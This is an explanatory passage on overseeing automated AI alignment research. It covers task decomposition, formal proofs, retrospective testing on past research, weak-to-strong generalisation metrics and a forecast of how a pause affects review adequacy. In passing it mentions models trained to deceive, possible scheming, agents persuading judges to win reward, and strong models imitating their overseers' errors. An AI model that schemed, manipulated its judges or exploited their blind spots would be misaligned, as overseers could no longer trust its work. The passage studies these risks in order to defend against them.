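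Decomposition, as in debate, is meant to break a judgement that people get wrong into smaller ones that they get right. It assumes that systematic error shrinks as questions get smaller. Bowkis and colleagues think this may not hold for safety assessments, because some of the smaller questions are still fuzzy. One such question might be how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to deceive shows about whether a different model is scheming. Experts could well disagree about the answer, and a wrong answer would undermine every conclusion based on it.

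Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but the answers then have to be combined. Existing protocols mostly treat this step as simple, even though the answers in a safety assessment are uncertain and depend on one another, as with the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest sandwiching experiments with deliberately correlated evidence. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those results, and its success would show how much had been preserved. People would have fewer papers to check, though an error shared by all the original research would survive.

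More direct help for judges, such as better training, clearer interfaces and structured discussion, depends on people being able to recognise a fault once they look in the right place. Bowkis and colleagues think such help is worth providing but probably not enough.

### Formal checks

A proof checker removes systematic error from the steps of a proof but not from the statement being proved. For alignment, people would have to write a statement that describes mathematically a superintelligent system and what counts as safe behaviour, and they could get it wrong.

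Irving nevertheless expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, since agents can't use persuasion to get the reward for a proof. A theorem that an oversight protocol fails in a simple model would be useful even if the model left a lot out, because developers would learn of an obstacle. A theorem that a protocol succeeds is only as reassuring as its assumptions, and judging those is conceptual research.

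### Waiting for outcomes

Science has often overcome systematic errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They eventually gave up the idea because of an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to show that whole fields can be wrong and that repeated testing can correct them. This correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology.

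Relying on outcomes assumes that errors will be noticed before they do irreversible harm. That assumption is reasonable for a drug trial or a software update, but Griffin says it may fail for alignment. Past outcomes are safer to use. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes, code and early results of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then testing whether they reach the conclusions that turned out to be right. This could reveal systematic errors without deploying anything, at least for the kinds of questions research has already settled.

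### Letting a strong model outgrow its teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested weak-to-strong generalisation, the training of a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They measured the result as

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

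The students usually did better than their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, when the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. Results were much poorer for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to judging excellence of those tested. On that task, ordinary training typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels.

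Whether the method works depends on the kind of error in the labels. If a teacher gets 20% of the labels wrong at random, no student can predict the errors, so it does best by learning the right answers and could in principle reach 100% accuracy. If the teacher has the same 20% error rate but mislabels answers whenever they sound confident, a capable student can learn that rule too. It would then match the labels perfectly but be right only 80% of the time. Burns and colleagues saw this as an important difference between their experiments and the future case, since very capable models may be especially good at imitating human errors.

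Researchers have since had AI agents search for methods that raise the gap-recovered score. Calculating that score requires correct labels for the ceiling, so researchers can use it only on tasks where they already have ground truth. A related approach avoids weak labels and trains a model on a checkable task that resembles the real one. For example, researchers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it can then design good new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that such training can be no better than the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model learns to predict a flawed measure.

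Both approaches assume that what a model learns on work people can judge will carry over to work they can't. Checking that assumption requires either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether it will, or a way to judge the harder work, which is the original problem.

### Slowing down until judging catches up

Irving thinks AI development should slow down now, or should have slowed already. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, such as the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, could be enough to slow it. One of his reasons, which concerns oversight directly, is that the methods that work for alignment may cost two to ten times as much as those that don't, and a company in a close race can't easily afford them. In Patel's summary, Christiano argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets.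 Otherwise, if the developers saw their models going wrong and stopped, someone who had stolen the models or secrets could continue the work.

A pause in AI progress gains more time if reviewers keep improving during it. In the earlier forecast, the length of tasks AI can do doubled every 3.6 months, reviewers' speed doubled every 7.2 months, and review became inadequate in April 2028. If AI stood still for six months while reviewers kept improving, that date would be delayed by a year, to April 2029. The pause itself accounts for six months of the delay, and AI would then take another six months to offset the reviewers' gains. If reviewers didn't improve during the pause, the delay would be only six months. To keep review from ever becoming inadequate, developers would have to slow AI's progress permanently to the rate at which review improves, which on these figures means halving it.

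This calculation covers only the time that review takes. Slowing down does not by itself reduce systematic error, since judges who share a blind spot will still share it after six months. Slowing down helps if researchers use the time to find such errors, for instance by planting faults in research and counting how many the judges miss, and if developers agree beforehand what result would persuade them to continue. Carlsmith is hopeful about automating alignment research but also considers restraint extremely important, because even good automated researchers need time to do the work and people need time to check it.
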